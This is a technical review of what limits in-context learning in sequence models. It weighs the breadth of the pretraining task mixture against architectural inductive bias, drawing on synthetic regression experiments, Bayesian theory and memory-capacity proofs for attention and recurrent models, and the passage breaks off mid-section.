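# What limits in-context learning: the range of pretraining tasks or the architecture of the model

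## In-context learning and the two explanations of its limits

In-context learning is the ability of a sequence model to pick up a task from examples or instructions in its prompt, with no change to its weights. A sequence model predicts the next item in a series, such as a word or number, and its weights are the numerical parameters that determine the prediction. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce prediction error on a large body of sequences. In-context learning became widely known in 2020 with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that could translate French words when its prompt included a few translated pairs.

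The prompt 1, 3, 4, 12, 5 contains two worked examples, 1 → 3 and 4 → 12, and a query, 5. A model that infers the rule y = 3x from the examples will answer 15. A task is one input-output rule, and all rules of the form y = wx make up a task family. If nearly every pretraining sequence followed y = 2x, the model may have stored doubling in its weights, in which case it will answer 10 regardless of the examples. This is called in-weights learning, where the model answers from what it stored during training and ignores the examples in the prompt.

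In-context learning is hard to tell apart from in-weights learning, the recall of what a model memorised in training, when the prompt agrees with the training data, so a good test separates them. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, did this with Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters. In training, each character kept one fixed label, which a model could memorise. To measure in-context learning, they showed characters held out from training and randomly reassigned the labels 0 and 1 in every prompt, so the model could get the answer only from the prompt. To measure in-weights learning, they kept the trained labels and left the query's character out of the examples in the prompt. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, derive conditions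 on the data under which in-context learning appears and later fades during training.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, use the term more broadly for any learned use of earlier context that improves later predictions, from interpreting pronouns to following instructions. Most of the controlled evidence is about the narrower case of learning from input-output pairs.

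### Four kinds of model

Attention is the core operation of the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. At each position it compares the current item with the earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights, and takes a weighted sum. The model can therefore access earlier items directly, but the amount of computation grows with the square of the sequence's length.

A recurrent network reads one item at a time and updates a hidden state, a list of numbers of fixed size. The computation per item doesn't grow as the sequence gets longer, but everything the model will use later from earlier items has to fit into that state.

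State-space models, such as Mamba, also compress the past into a fixed-size state. Unlike older recurrent networks, they have an update rule that hardware can run in parallel over a whole training sequence. Mamba's update also depends on the current input, so the model can keep some items and let others decay.

A multilayer perceptron is a stack of layers that each multiply their input by a matrix of weights and apply a simple nonlinear function. It takes the whole prompt as one long vector and has no components designed specifically for sequences.

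### The standard test bed

This question is hard to study in large language models because their training text contains an enormous and unlisted variety of tasks. A correct answer may show that the model learned something from the prompt or only that it recognised a task it already knew. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by generating all the training data themselves.

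They drew a new function f for each training sequence. In the simplest case, f(x) = w·x, where w is a vector of 20 numbers drawn from a normal distribution. They also drew random inputs and wrote out each sequence as x1, f(x1), x2, f(x2) and so on. They trained a small transformer with 9.5 million parameters, starting from random weights, to predict each f(xi) from everything before it, minimizing the squared error averaged over all positions. Because f changes from one sequence to the next, the model cannot predict accurately by storing a single w in its weights.

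After training, they drew new functions and compared the model with least squares, the standard method of linear fitting, which recovers w exactly from 20 noise-free examples. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Memorised functions cannot account for this, because even the best match among the 32 million weight vectors used in training would leave an error of about 0.2. They then trained with only 10,000 vectors, where the best match would leave an error of about 0.5, and the transformer still reached a similarly low error.

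Because the researchers write the data generator, they know which functions could appear in training and how often. They can remove part of a family, change the number of distinct tasks, or mix two families in chosen proportions, and then test the model just outside the range it was trained on. They can also keep the data fixed and change the architecture. In *Is Attention Required for ICL?*, Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023) trained thirteen architectures from scratch on synthetic tasks because publicly available pretrained models differ in capacity, training time and data quality, and any of these differences could be mistaken for an effect of architecture.

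The drawback of this setup is that a 9.5-million-parameter network that reads vectors is very different from a commercial chatbot, which reads language. Garg and colleagues left open to what extent large language models learn from their prompts in the same way.

### Coverage or architecture

According to the coverage explanation, a model can learn in context only tasks close to its pretraining mixture, the distribution of tasks from which its training sequences come. During pretraining, the model acquires a set of rules and methods for fitting them, and it then uses the prompt to select one and set its details. The ability looks general where the mixture is dense but fails on tasks the mixture doesn't cover. *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, makes roughly this claim.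 The obvious remedy under this explanation is to broaden the mixture.

The rival explanation is architectural inductive bias, meaning what a model's structure makes easy, hard or impossible to learn, whatever the data. An architecture may be unable to learn some rules however many examples of them the mixture contains. It may generalize other rules far beyond the mixture because the solution it learns most easily happens to be a general one. In the Omniglot experiments of Chan and colleagues, transformers learned in context while recurrent networks with as many parameters, trained on the same data, did not, a difference that coverage alone cannot explain.

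The two explanations make different predictions. If the range of pretraining tasks sets the limit, widening that range should shift the limit, and changing the architecture should matter little. If the architecture sets it, two models with different architectures trained on identical sequences should fail in different cases, and adding more tasks of the same kind should not fix all of those failures.

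### What "inductive bias" means

The classic definition of inductive bias, which the computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave in 1980 and *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes, is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the training examples. This covers far more than architecture. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) also lists weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the order of the training data, and the optimisation algorithm. Even when discussing only architecture, people use "inductive bias" for three different properties, and they often mistake an argument about one for an argument about another.

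One limit is whether the architecture can represent the rule, meaning that some setting of its weights computes it. If no setting does, no mixture of pretraining tasks will help.

Architecture also affects how much width and memory a model needs for in-context learning. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) analyzes a version of linear regression in which the model may first have to find the relevant input somewhere earlier in the sequence. When the content of the sequence determines which input matters, attention can select it from the items it has kept. A state-space model has to preserve the candidates separately in its state, and in this analysis it needs exponentially greater width to match attention's rate of accumulated excess error. When the relevant input is at a known position, the state-space model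 needs strictly less memory than attention, so neither architecture is better in general.

By the universal approximation theorem, a large enough multilayer perceptron (MLP) can in principle approximate any continuous function, including one that learns from a prompt, but the theorem doesn't specify how much computation this takes, so it has to be measured. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, found that with enough computation, MLPs came close to the best possible error on short linear-regression prompts, as transformers did. On prompts with more than 26 examples, the plain MLP failed to learn in context at all.

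The remaining sense is what gradient training tends to find. Gradient training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to lower the error, so it may never reach a solution that exists. The textbook example is parity, the rule that reports whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. Transformers can represent parity but consistently fail to learn it. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, attribute this failure to sensitivity, the number of single-bit flips that change the output for a given string. For parity, flipping any bit of any string changes the output. They prove that, once inputs are long enough, a transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function with some low-sensitivity strings, so the weight settings that compute parity have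 zero volume. The theorem covers only the start of training, but in their experiments the bias towards low sensitivity persisted after training. The same transformers easily learned majority, the rule that reports whether ones outnumber zeros.

Parity here is a rule about whole strings, and the prompt contains no worked examples, so the result applies to in-context learning only by analogy. Still, it shows that little follows from a proof that some transformer could implement a particular learning method.

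### Three grades of novelty

Calling a task "new" can mean three things.

An *unseen task* is a new draw from the training distribution. In the test bed, it is a weight vector w that did not appear in training but comes from the same normal distribution as the training vectors.

An *unseen region* is a part of the family that the researchers left out of training. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, treated each w as a point on a sphere, trained only on points within a set angle of one fixed direction, and tested on the rest. The test tasks are still linear, but their vectors point in directions absent from training.

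An *unseen family* has a form that did not appear in training. For example, if a model was trained on straight lines and cosine waves separately, sums of a line and a wave are an unseen family.

Much of the disagreement comes from mixing these up, and inconsistent use of "out-of-distribution" adds to the confusion. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, counts a prompt as in-distribution only when its task vector was used in pretraining. Goddard and colleagues also count a novel vector as in-distribution if it comes from the trained part of the sphere. Garg and colleagues apply "out-of-distribution" to prompts with noisy answers or rescaled inputs, where the underlying rule is still linear. The sentence "transformers generalise out of distribution" can therefore be true in one paper and false in another without any conflict in the data.

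The grades also provide different evidence about the coverage explanation. Success on unseen tasks is consistent with it, because a dense mixture contains similar vectors around each new one. Success in an unseen region is harder to reconcile with it, at least in a strict version. Failure on an unseen family fits it well, but doesn't show whether the same model could generalize to an unseen region within a family it was trained on.

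Whether a task belongs to a new family or to a new region of the training family depends partly on how the family is described. Garg and colleagues trained one transformer only on small two-layer neural networks built from the function max(0, z), and it then learned linear functions from prompts, with an error of 0.05 after 50 examples and 0.01 after 100. Linear functions are a small part of the family the model trained on, because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) equals z, so a two-layer network of this type can be exactly linear. The result can therefore look like success on an unseen family when it is success within the training family. The distinction is harder to draw in language, where, as Yadlowsky and colleagues point out, it is much less clear how to define a task family.

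### Why both can be true

A finite set of examples does not by itself determine the output for a new input. In the prompt 1 → 3, 4 → 12, the rule y = 3x fits both pairs, and so does y = 3x + c(x − 1)(x − 4) for any number c. At the query 5, the second formula gives 15 + 4c, which can be any number. A learner that answers 15 must therefore have some basis other than the two pairs for preferring the straight line.

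The same gap exists in pretraining. Suppose that every training sequence had a slope between 0 and 2. One model might learn to fit whatever slope the examples show, while another might do the same but cap its estimate at 2. Their training errors would be identical, but on the prompt above, the first would answer 15 and the second 10. Since both fit the training data equally well, which one training produces depends on the architecture and the training procedure. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) concludes from the no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory that generalisation requires some set of preferences over functions, or inductive bias, and that every learning algorithm does better on some distributions than on others. This shows that some bias is necessary, but not how wide a range of data a particular bias suits. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*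 (2026) notes that the wide success of transformers suggests that their bias suits a great deal of real-world data.

The effect of an architecture's inductive bias depends on the training data. If every training sequence had followed y = 2x, a model could have avoided all errors by doubling its input, so even an architecture ideally suited to linear fitting would not have needed to learn from the examples in its context. The Omniglot experiments support this: transformers also failed to learn in context when trained on data without the right statistical properties.

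The term "inductive bias" is also ambiguous, because a model learns in two stages, first in pretraining and then from the prompt. When the model learns from the prompt, the pretraining mixture is itself a source of bias, and it is why a model given two examples favours a line over a parabola. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) attributes the inductive bias of TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, mainly to its pretraining on a huge range of synthetic tasks and not to any structure specific to tables. Some of the dispute between "coverage" and "inductive bias" is about which stage of learning people mean.

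How much each explanation accounts for may vary between settings. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compares two one-layer attention architectures on the same family of nonlinear tasks and maps where each has the advantage. Which one does better depends on the amount of pretraining data, the number of distinct tasks and the length of the prompts, so even for a single task family, a ranking of architectures holds only for a particular training setup.

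## Theory of the training mixture: what a Bayesian learner can do with a new task

The coverage explanation can be stated exactly in Bayesian terms. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every task it considers possible (the prior) and updates these probabilities as examples arrive. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that in-context learning works this way.

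They argue that a model predicts the next word of an ordinary document better if it has identified what the document is about, so it learns during pretraining to infer this "latent concept" from the text so far. The examples in a prompt share a task, and the model can use the same ability to identify it even though nobody trained the model on prompts. On GINC, a small synthetic dataset they built to test the idea, transformers and LSTMs (an older kind of recurrent network) both learned in context. Attention was therefore not necessary on GINC, whereas the recurrent networks failed in the Omniglot experiments.

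Bayes' rule gives the update. The probability of a task after the prompt, its posterior probability, is proportional to

prior probability of the task × probability that the task would produce these examples.

To answer the query, the learner averages the answers each task would give, weighted by the tasks' posterior probabilities. This average, the posterior mean, has the lowest expected squared error of any prediction. Pretraining in the regression test bed minimises squared error on sequences from the mixture, so no model can reach a lower loss there than the posterior mean with the mixture as its prior. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 textbook, calls in-context learning "amortized" Bayesian inference. The model learns the inference rule once, which takes a lot of computation, and then reuses it on every prompt with little computation, along with whatever assumptions the mixture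 contained.

If a task has zero prior probability, the product above is zero however well the task fits the examples, so a Bayesian learner can never infer it.

### Two predictors and one prompt

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, write out the posterior mean for two priors. Each output is w·x plus normally distributed noise with variance σ².

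The memorising predictor assumes that the task is one of the M vectors w₁, …, w_M seen in training, all equally likely. Its estimate is a weighted average of them:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−Eⱼ/2σ²)

Here Eᵢ is the sum of wᵢ's squared errors on the examples in the prompt, so vectors that fit badly get very little weight.

The generalising predictor takes as its prior the standard normal distribution from which the researchers drew the training vectors. Its posterior mean is ridge regression, which is least squares with a slight pull towards zero:

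ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

The rows of X are the example inputs, y is the vector of their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. When the input is a single number, the formula reduces to ŵ = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²).

Suppose the only training tasks were y = x and y = 2x, with noise variance 0.25, and the prompt contains the examples (1, 4) and (2, 8) and the query 3. The true rule is y = 4x, so the right answer is 12. The rule y = x misses the two outputs by 3 and 6, so its E is 45. The rule y = 2x misses by 2 and 4, so its E is 20. Their weights are proportional to exp(−90) and exp(−40), which gives y = 2x almost all the probability, and the memorising predictor answers about 6. Ridge regression estimates a slope of (4 + 16)/(1 + 4 + 0.25) = 20/5.25 = 3.81 and answers about 11.4.

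More examples don't help the memorising predictor. Its slope is a weighted average of 1 and 2, so it always stays in that range, and a longer prompt only shifts more weight to y = 2x. Bayes' rule compares the candidates only with one another, so a candidate can get nearly all the weight even if it fits the examples very badly. Ridge regression, by contrast, reaches a slope of 3.98 once the squared inputs add up to 50.

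The memorising predictor is more accurate than ridge regression on the pretraining tasks. Given the single example (1, 1.8) from the rule y = 2x, it estimates a slope of 1.77, while ridge regression estimates 1.44. A model that perfectly minimised its training loss on any finite list of tasks, however long, would therefore become the memorising predictor. Raventós and colleagues found, however, that transformers trained on enough distinct tasks depart from it.

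The example also shows a limit of the Bayesian account. For y = 2x to produce the outputs 4 and 8, the noise would have to be four and then eight standard deviations from zero, so a prompt like this practically never occurs in pretraining. The training loss therefore barely depends on the model's answer to it, and the architecture and training procedure determine that answer, as in the earlier example of models trained on slopes between 0 and 2.

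### Unlikely tasks and impossible ones

A slope of 4 is also improbable under ridge regression's prior, where its density is about 1/3,000 of the density at a slope of zero. Two examples were enough to overcome that, so whether the prior is zero matters far more than how large it is.

Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, turn this into a rate. They consider a Bayes-optimal learner, a true task θ* and a prompt with T examples, and measure how different the data from the inferred task would look from the data of the true one. Their bound on this difference is, up to a constant factor,

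log(1/π(θ*)) / T,

plus a term of order (log T)/T that barely depends on the prior. π(θ*) is the density of the pretraining mixture at the true task. A rare task therefore needs more examples, but only in proportion to the logarithm of its rarity. If the density is zero, the bound breaks down, and a sharper version of the theorem shows that the error no longer vanishes as the prompt grows.

This gives a reason to prefer heavy-tailed mixtures, in which extreme tasks are rare but still have non-negligible probability. At a slope of 10, log(1/π) is about 51 for a normal distribution of slopes with variance 1, and under 10 for a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed choice, scaled to the same variance. At a slope of 1.5 the normal distribution does slightly better, at 2.0 against 2.8, because the heavy-tailed distribution puts less probability on moderate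 slopes and more on extreme ones.

Heavy tails make pretraining harder, however. A real model trains on a finite number N of tasks, and a finite sample represents a heavy-tailed mixture poorly because it may miss the extreme tasks or be dominated by one of them. Azizian and Hasan bound the difference between the model's average error over the whole mixture and its training error. The bound fails with a small probability δ. It shrinks as 1/√N but also contains the factor δ^(−1/q), where q is the highest whole-number power of the task's size whose average is finite. Heavier tails make q smaller and this factor larger. At a 1% chance of failure, the factor is 10 for a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and about 1.7 for one with ten. The bound also grows with the sequence length T and with how strongly each value depends on earlier ones, so N has to be much larger than T.

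They tested the trade-off on transformers, starting with linear regression on 64-example prompts. The training tasks came from distributions with equal variance but different tails, and the test tasks came from a normal distribution whose centre they shifted by increasing amounts. When every training sequence had a new task, light tails gave the lowest error at small shifts and heavy tails at large ones. When they limited the number of training tasks, the heavy-tailed distributions lost their advantage.

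They also used stochastic processes, in which a quantity changes randomly over time and the model predicts its next value. An Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process keeps drifting back to a fixed average, and each task has its own average and speed of return. Heavy-tailed mixtures again did better at large shifts. In a stochastic Volterra process, the whole past continues to influence the present, to a degree the researchers can set. When they cut the number of training tasks from 5,000 to 500, the error tripled for processes with long memory but barely changed for those with short memory. These experiments measure prediction error, not which task the model inferred, so they support the account of task selection only indirectly.

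### What a shift costs

Other bounds separate the part of the error that any learner would make from the part due to a particular model. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split the average error exactly into two pieces:

error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The posterior variance is the uncertainty about the task that remains after the prompt, even for an ideal learner. The Bayes gap is the distance between the trained model's predictions and those of the ideal learner. When test tasks come from the training mixture, architecture can affect the error only through the Bayes gap. For a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention, Wakayama and Suzuki prove that the gap narrows as the number of pretraining prompts and their length grow, down to a limit set by the size of the network.

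They also prove that when the mixture contains several task families, uncertainty about which family is right falls exponentially with the number of examples. In the worked example, just two examples separated y = x from y = 2x by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹. Once the learner has identified the family, the only remaining difficulty is learning the task within it. A broad mixture of families therefore adds little to an ideal learner's error at test time.

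An earlier study provides similar evidence. *Transformers as Algorithms* (Li, Ildiz and colleagues, 2023) found that error on unseen tasks depended on how complex the tasks were and how many the model had trained on, and hardly at all on the size of the transformer. The study compared only transformers, so it doesn't show that a different architecture would have done equally well.

For test tasks that follow a different distribution from the training tasks, Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, prove a bound of the form

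error ≤ 4R√((χ² + 1) × G) + 2B.

B is the error of the ideal Bayesian predictor on the test tasks, G is the trained model's Bayes gap on the training mixture, and R is a cap on the size of the outputs. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how much more probable some tasks are under the test distribution than under the training mixture. It multiplies only G, so if the mixture covers the test tasks at all, a larger model and more pretraining data can make this part of the error as small as desired.

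This can take an enormous amount of pretraining. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and centres 4 apart, χ² is about 8.9 million, so G has to be millions of times smaller to give the same guarantee as without a shift. If the test distribution gives any probability to tasks that the mixture excludes, χ² is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

*A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) uses a less strict measure, the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The loss increases at most linearly with this distance between the training and test distributions of tasks. The distance can be small even when the two distributions don't overlap, which suggests that performance declines gradually rather than abruptly just outside the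 mixture. This is consistent with Ma and colleagues' result because both results are upper limits, and an infinite upper limit doesn't mean that the actual error is large.

### A learner that cannot memorise

Bounds say how bad the error could be. For a simple enough model it is possible to calculate what the error is, and Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, did this for a single layer of linear attention, which leaves out the step that turns comparisons into normalised weights. They show that, apart from a term that depends on the squared outputs, the model's prediction reduces to

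ŷ = x_query · Γ · (average of yᵢxᵢ over the examples).

The average of yᵢxᵢ is a rough estimate of the task vector w, distorted by the spread of the inputs. Pretraining can adjust only the matrix Γ, which has to correct the distortion.

In the one-dimensional example above, Γ is a single number g. Without noise or the squared-output term, the prediction is g × (average of x²) × w × x_query, which is proportional to the true slope w. The value of g that minimises the training error is therefore the same whichever slopes appeared in training. A linear-attention model trained only on y = x and y = 2x would have the same percentage error on y = 4x as on y = 2x, even though y = 4x has zero prior probability. The model has nowhere to store a list of slopes, so it can't implement the memorising predictor, even though doing so would lower its training loss.

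When inputs have d dimensions, the training tasks must at least span every direction, which takes about d tasks. Lu and colleagues derive the error for large d, partly by heuristic arguments that they check against simulations. They hold fixed the ratios of prompt length to d, of distinct training tasks to d (κ), and of training sequences to d². They measure generalisation by how much the error on new tasks exceeds the error on training tasks. With long prompts, plentiful training sequences and very little noise, this gap is 1 − κ when κ is below 1 and zero when it is above. Geometry would suggest this result, since k training tasks span only k of the d directions and leave a fraction 1 − κ of a new task uncovered. With shorter prompts the change is less abrupt, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/κ.

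The memorising predictor needs a training vector close to each new one, and the number required grows exponentially with d. This is why the best match was so poor even among 32 million vectors in the 20-dimensional test bed of Garg and colleagues. Both predictors have the same training tasks here, so they differ on a new task only because of their form. The coverage a learner needs therefore depends partly on its architecture.

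More data doesn't always help in this model. Without regularisation, the error on new tasks rises sharply when the number of training sequences is close to d², the number of parameters in Γ, and then falls again. Lu and colleagues found that the peak moves with d² in softmax transformers too. In some settings, longer prompts also increase the error.

A later calculation, *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), follows the loss during training. With few distinct tasks, the test loss rises as the model memorises them, while with many it falls steadily. In another, Gu and colleagues compared two attention models on nonlinear tasks and found that training on more distinct tasks narrowed the performance gap between trained and unseen tasks for both. One model became less accurate on the training tasks, while the other mainly improved on new ones.

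### Tasks that vary in the wrong directions

Lu and colleagues drew training and test tasks from the same distribution, with equal variance in all directions. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, dropped both assumptions. They kept the same linear-attention model but drew the training tasks from a normal distribution with covariance C_train and the test tasks from one with covariance C_test. A covariance matrix records how much the tasks vary in each direction. They then calculated the test error for any pair of covariances and found that it splits in two:

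test error = scalar term + misalignment term

The scalar term depends on the overall size of the test tasks but not on their directions. The misalignment term is the test variance in each direction times a penalty, averaged over all directions. The penalty is highest in the directions where training tasks varied least.

A simplified version of the measure is the average diagonal entry of C_test × C_train⁻¹. For example, the training tasks might have a variance of 1.8 in one direction and 0.2 in another. If the test tasks have the same variances, the measure is 1. If the variances are swapped, it rises to about 4.6, although the total variation is the same. If that same total variation is all in the first direction, the measure falls to about 0.56, so the model does better on this narrow set than on its own training distribution.

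The full penalty also reflects that the model can't learn C_train exactly. It is trained on only k tasks, and the limited length of each task's prompt acts like extra noise. Directions in which the training tasks vary by less than this noise are hard to tell from directions in which they don't vary at all.

This is also why more training tasks can hurt. With more distinct tasks, the model estimates C_train better, which lowers the penalty in directions the training tasks use but does almost nothing in directions they barely use. More tasks are also harder to fit with the same number of sequences, so pretraining leaves more error, and the formula magnifies that error most in the weakly covered directions. In simulations with 120 dimensions, Letey and colleagues found that adding tasks steadily reduced the error when the test distribution matched the training distribution. When they tested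 on poorly aligned directions, the error could fall and then rise, or rise throughout.

Letey and colleagues show that when training tasks are few, the best training distribution differs from the test distribution. The variances of their test tasks declined across directions as a power law, and they varied how steeply the training variances declined. With few training tasks, a somewhat steeper decline gave a lower test error than an exact match, because the model learned the most important directions well instead of learning all of them badly. If the decline was too steep, the training tasks covered too little of the test tasks and the error rose. The advantage of a steeper decline shrank as the number of tasks grew.

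Azizian and Hasan reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. In both analyses, a wider spread of tasks helps only if there are enough distinct tasks to cover it. A recommendation to broaden the mixture is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how many tasks there will be and where the test tasks are likely to lie.

To test the measure outside the linear model, Letey and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with softmax attention and ranked test distributions by predicted difficulty. The rank correlation with the actual error was 0.99. The simplified measure used above reached 0.96, so most of the predictive power comes from matching directions rather than from the refinements. The task was still linear regression, in 20 dimensions.

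### What the theory leaves out

Most exact results concern linear tasks, often with a single layer of linear attention, but a few go further. In *How Data Mixing Shapes In-Context Learning*, Demir and Doğan (2025) add a nonlinear multilayer perceptron after the attention layer and train on several data sources at once. They prove that the model's error matches that of a polynomial predictor, and that the best sources have little noise and tasks concentrated in certain directions. They update the perceptron's first layer only once to make the mathematics tractable.

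Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Nonlinear Transformers Learn and Generalize in In-Context Learning?*, analyse gradient training of a one-layer transformer with softmax attention. In their classification tasks, each input contains one of a set of patterns, and the task determines which pattern gets which label. They prove that the trained model can handle certain new patterns that are linear combinations of the old ones. It can do this because attention selects the examples that contain the same pattern as the query and the model copies their label, which doesn't require having seen the pattern before. As in the linear-attention results, this generalisation beyond the training tasks depends on the architecture.

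The theory also mostly assumes that training reaches the optimum. Azizian and Hasan's result on selecting tasks describes a Bayes-optimal predictor. Lu, Letey and their colleagues calculate the best Γ from a formula, which is possible because their model is linear in its parameters. Gradient training of a deep transformer is not guaranteed to reach the optimum, and it can settle on a solution that matches neither predictor.

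For language, it isn't clear which tasks have zero prior probability. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) treat the wording of an instruction separately from the task. They prove that if the task was in the pretraining mixture but the instruction wasn't, enough examples can outweigh the unfamiliar instruction. The proof has to assume a fixed way of extending the model's predictions to unseen instructions, because the pretraining distribution doesn't determine one. For a task missing from the mixture, they consider a plan that breaks it into familiar subtasks. If something supplies the plan, a learner limited to its prior could complete the new task without inferring it as a whole.

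## Theory of the architecture: what attention and recurrent models can compute from a prompt

The ideal learner of the previous section has access to the whole prompt and can do any calculation on it. A real model can use only the operations its architecture provides and the information it has kept from the prompt. Attention's record of earlier items grows with the prompt, while the state of a recurrent or state-space model stays the same size. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a language model with seven billion parameters, a standard attention layer holds about 500 megabytes after 32,000 tokens (the words and word pieces such a model reads). A layer of Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent design, holds about one megabyte regardless of prompt length.

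For some tasks, a model needs to keep only a small summary of the examples. Ridge regression uses the examples only through XᵀX and Xᵀy, which together contain 420 numbers for 20-dimensional inputs. A model can add each new example's contribution to these totals and then discard the example, so a state of fixed size is enough for any number of examples.

A prompt might list the pairs dax → 7, wug → 2 and blick → 9, then end with the query wug. The answer is 2, but no formula connects the words to the numbers, so the model has to retain every pair until it reaches the query. This task is called associative recall, and many prompts with worked examples depend on it, including the Omniglot prompts with randomly assigned labels.

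### How attention looks things up

In attention, each earlier item has a key vector and a value, and the current item has a query vector. The layer takes the dot product of the query with each key. The softmax function then exponentiates these scores and divides each exponential by their sum, which gives weights that add up to 1.

Suppose the keys are (1, 0) for dax, (0, 1) for wug and (0.6, 0.8) for blick. A query for dax has dot products of 1, 0 and 0.6 with them. If the model multiplies these scores by 20 before exponentiating, dax gets 99.97% of the weight and the output is 7.001.

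Linear attention leaves out the exponential, so the model only needs to keep a running total of key × value. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) shows that this makes it a recurrent network, with a state of d² + d numbers for a single head of width d. In the example, the total is (12.4, 9.2), and the query (1, 0) returns 12.4 instead of 7 because the result includes part of blick's value. A better update could store (7, 2), which is right for dax and wug but returns 5.8 for blick, because two numbers read out this way can't store three unrelated pairs.

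### Proofs that a fixed state runs out

The same limit applies however a recurrent model uses its state. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves this for copying, where a model reads a random string and has to repeat it. Once the model has read the string, its output depends only on its state, so a state of B bits allows at most 2^B different outputs. There are 26^L strings of L letters, so a model with 1,000 bits of state must fail on more than half of all 213-letter strings. Each additional letter divides the maximum fraction it can copy by 26.

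They also construct a two-layer transformer that copies a string by finding the earlier occurrence of the last n letters and outputting the letter that followed. It can fail only if the string contains the same run of n letters twice, which has a probability below 0.4% for 1,000 random letters and n = 6. The transformer's width needs to grow only with the logarithm of the string's length. Its record of the prompt still grows in proportion to the length, but the counting argument shows that no model can copy random strings with a much smaller record.

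*RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (Wen, Dang and Lyu, 2024) extends the limit to tasks with one-token answers, including associative recall. After a recurrent model reads a list of pairs, it must answer any query about them from its final state alone. If the model can answer every query, the whole list can be recovered from that state, so the state must be large enough to store the list. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, doesn't help, because the model has to write those steps from the same state. A transformer of fixed width and depth can solve these tasks at any length if the precision of its numbers grows slightly with the length.

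Wen and colleagues show that the same memory limit applies to deciding whether a list of connections forms a tree (a network with exactly one path between any two points), although the need for retrieval is less obvious in this task.

These bounds are less severe in practice than they sound. The amount a recurrent model can retrieve grows in proportion to the size of its state, and real states are large. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each could hold at least 2,000 tokens from a 50,000-token vocabulary. Ordinary text is also predictable, so a state can hold more of it than of random letters. If the query comes before the list, a recurrent model only has to store the query and check each item for a match. State-space models that Jelassi and colleagues trained on this version of the task solved much longer prompts than any in training.

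Experiments on trained models support the link between recall and state size. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) finds that the effective size of the state determines a simplified Mamba's recall accuracy. In *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026), gated linear attention needed a larger state as the number of pairs grew, while softmax attention remained almost perfect.

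### What transformers cannot track

Transformers have a different weakness, which is keeping track of a long series of changes. Suppose a prompt describes five cups and a long series of swaps, and the question is where the ball ends up. Merrill and colleagues explain that a transformer of fixed depth can compute only functions in TC⁰, the class of problems that shallow, highly parallel circuits can solve. Following the cups through any number of swaps is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class most complexity theorists believe is larger than TC⁰. If they are right, no fixed-depth transformer can do this in a single pass.

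Mamba is recurrent but has the same limit as the transformer because its updates are too simple. A version of Gated DeltaNet whose updates can swap stored values can follow the cups. Merrill and colleagues combine the two difficulties in a program that repeatedly swaps some variables, then uses one of them to look up an entry in a long list. They prove that a hybrid of attention and Gated DeltaNet layers can solve this for any number of swaps and any length of list. A recurrent model can't solve it, and under the same conjecture neither can a transformer.

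Chain of thought removes the transformer's limit, since the model can write down the position of the cups after every swap. Chain of thought alone doesn't remove the recurrent model's limit, but Wen and colleagues prove that adding a single transformer layer does, if the network can also use chain of thought. Several recent large models, including Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, already mix recurrent and transformer layers.

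### Learning and lookup in the same prompt

Copying and recall test retrieval alone, while the standard regression test bed tests learning with almost no retrieval. Arda and colleagues combine them in their version of linear regression, where the output at step s is

y_s = x_ρ(s) · θ + noise.

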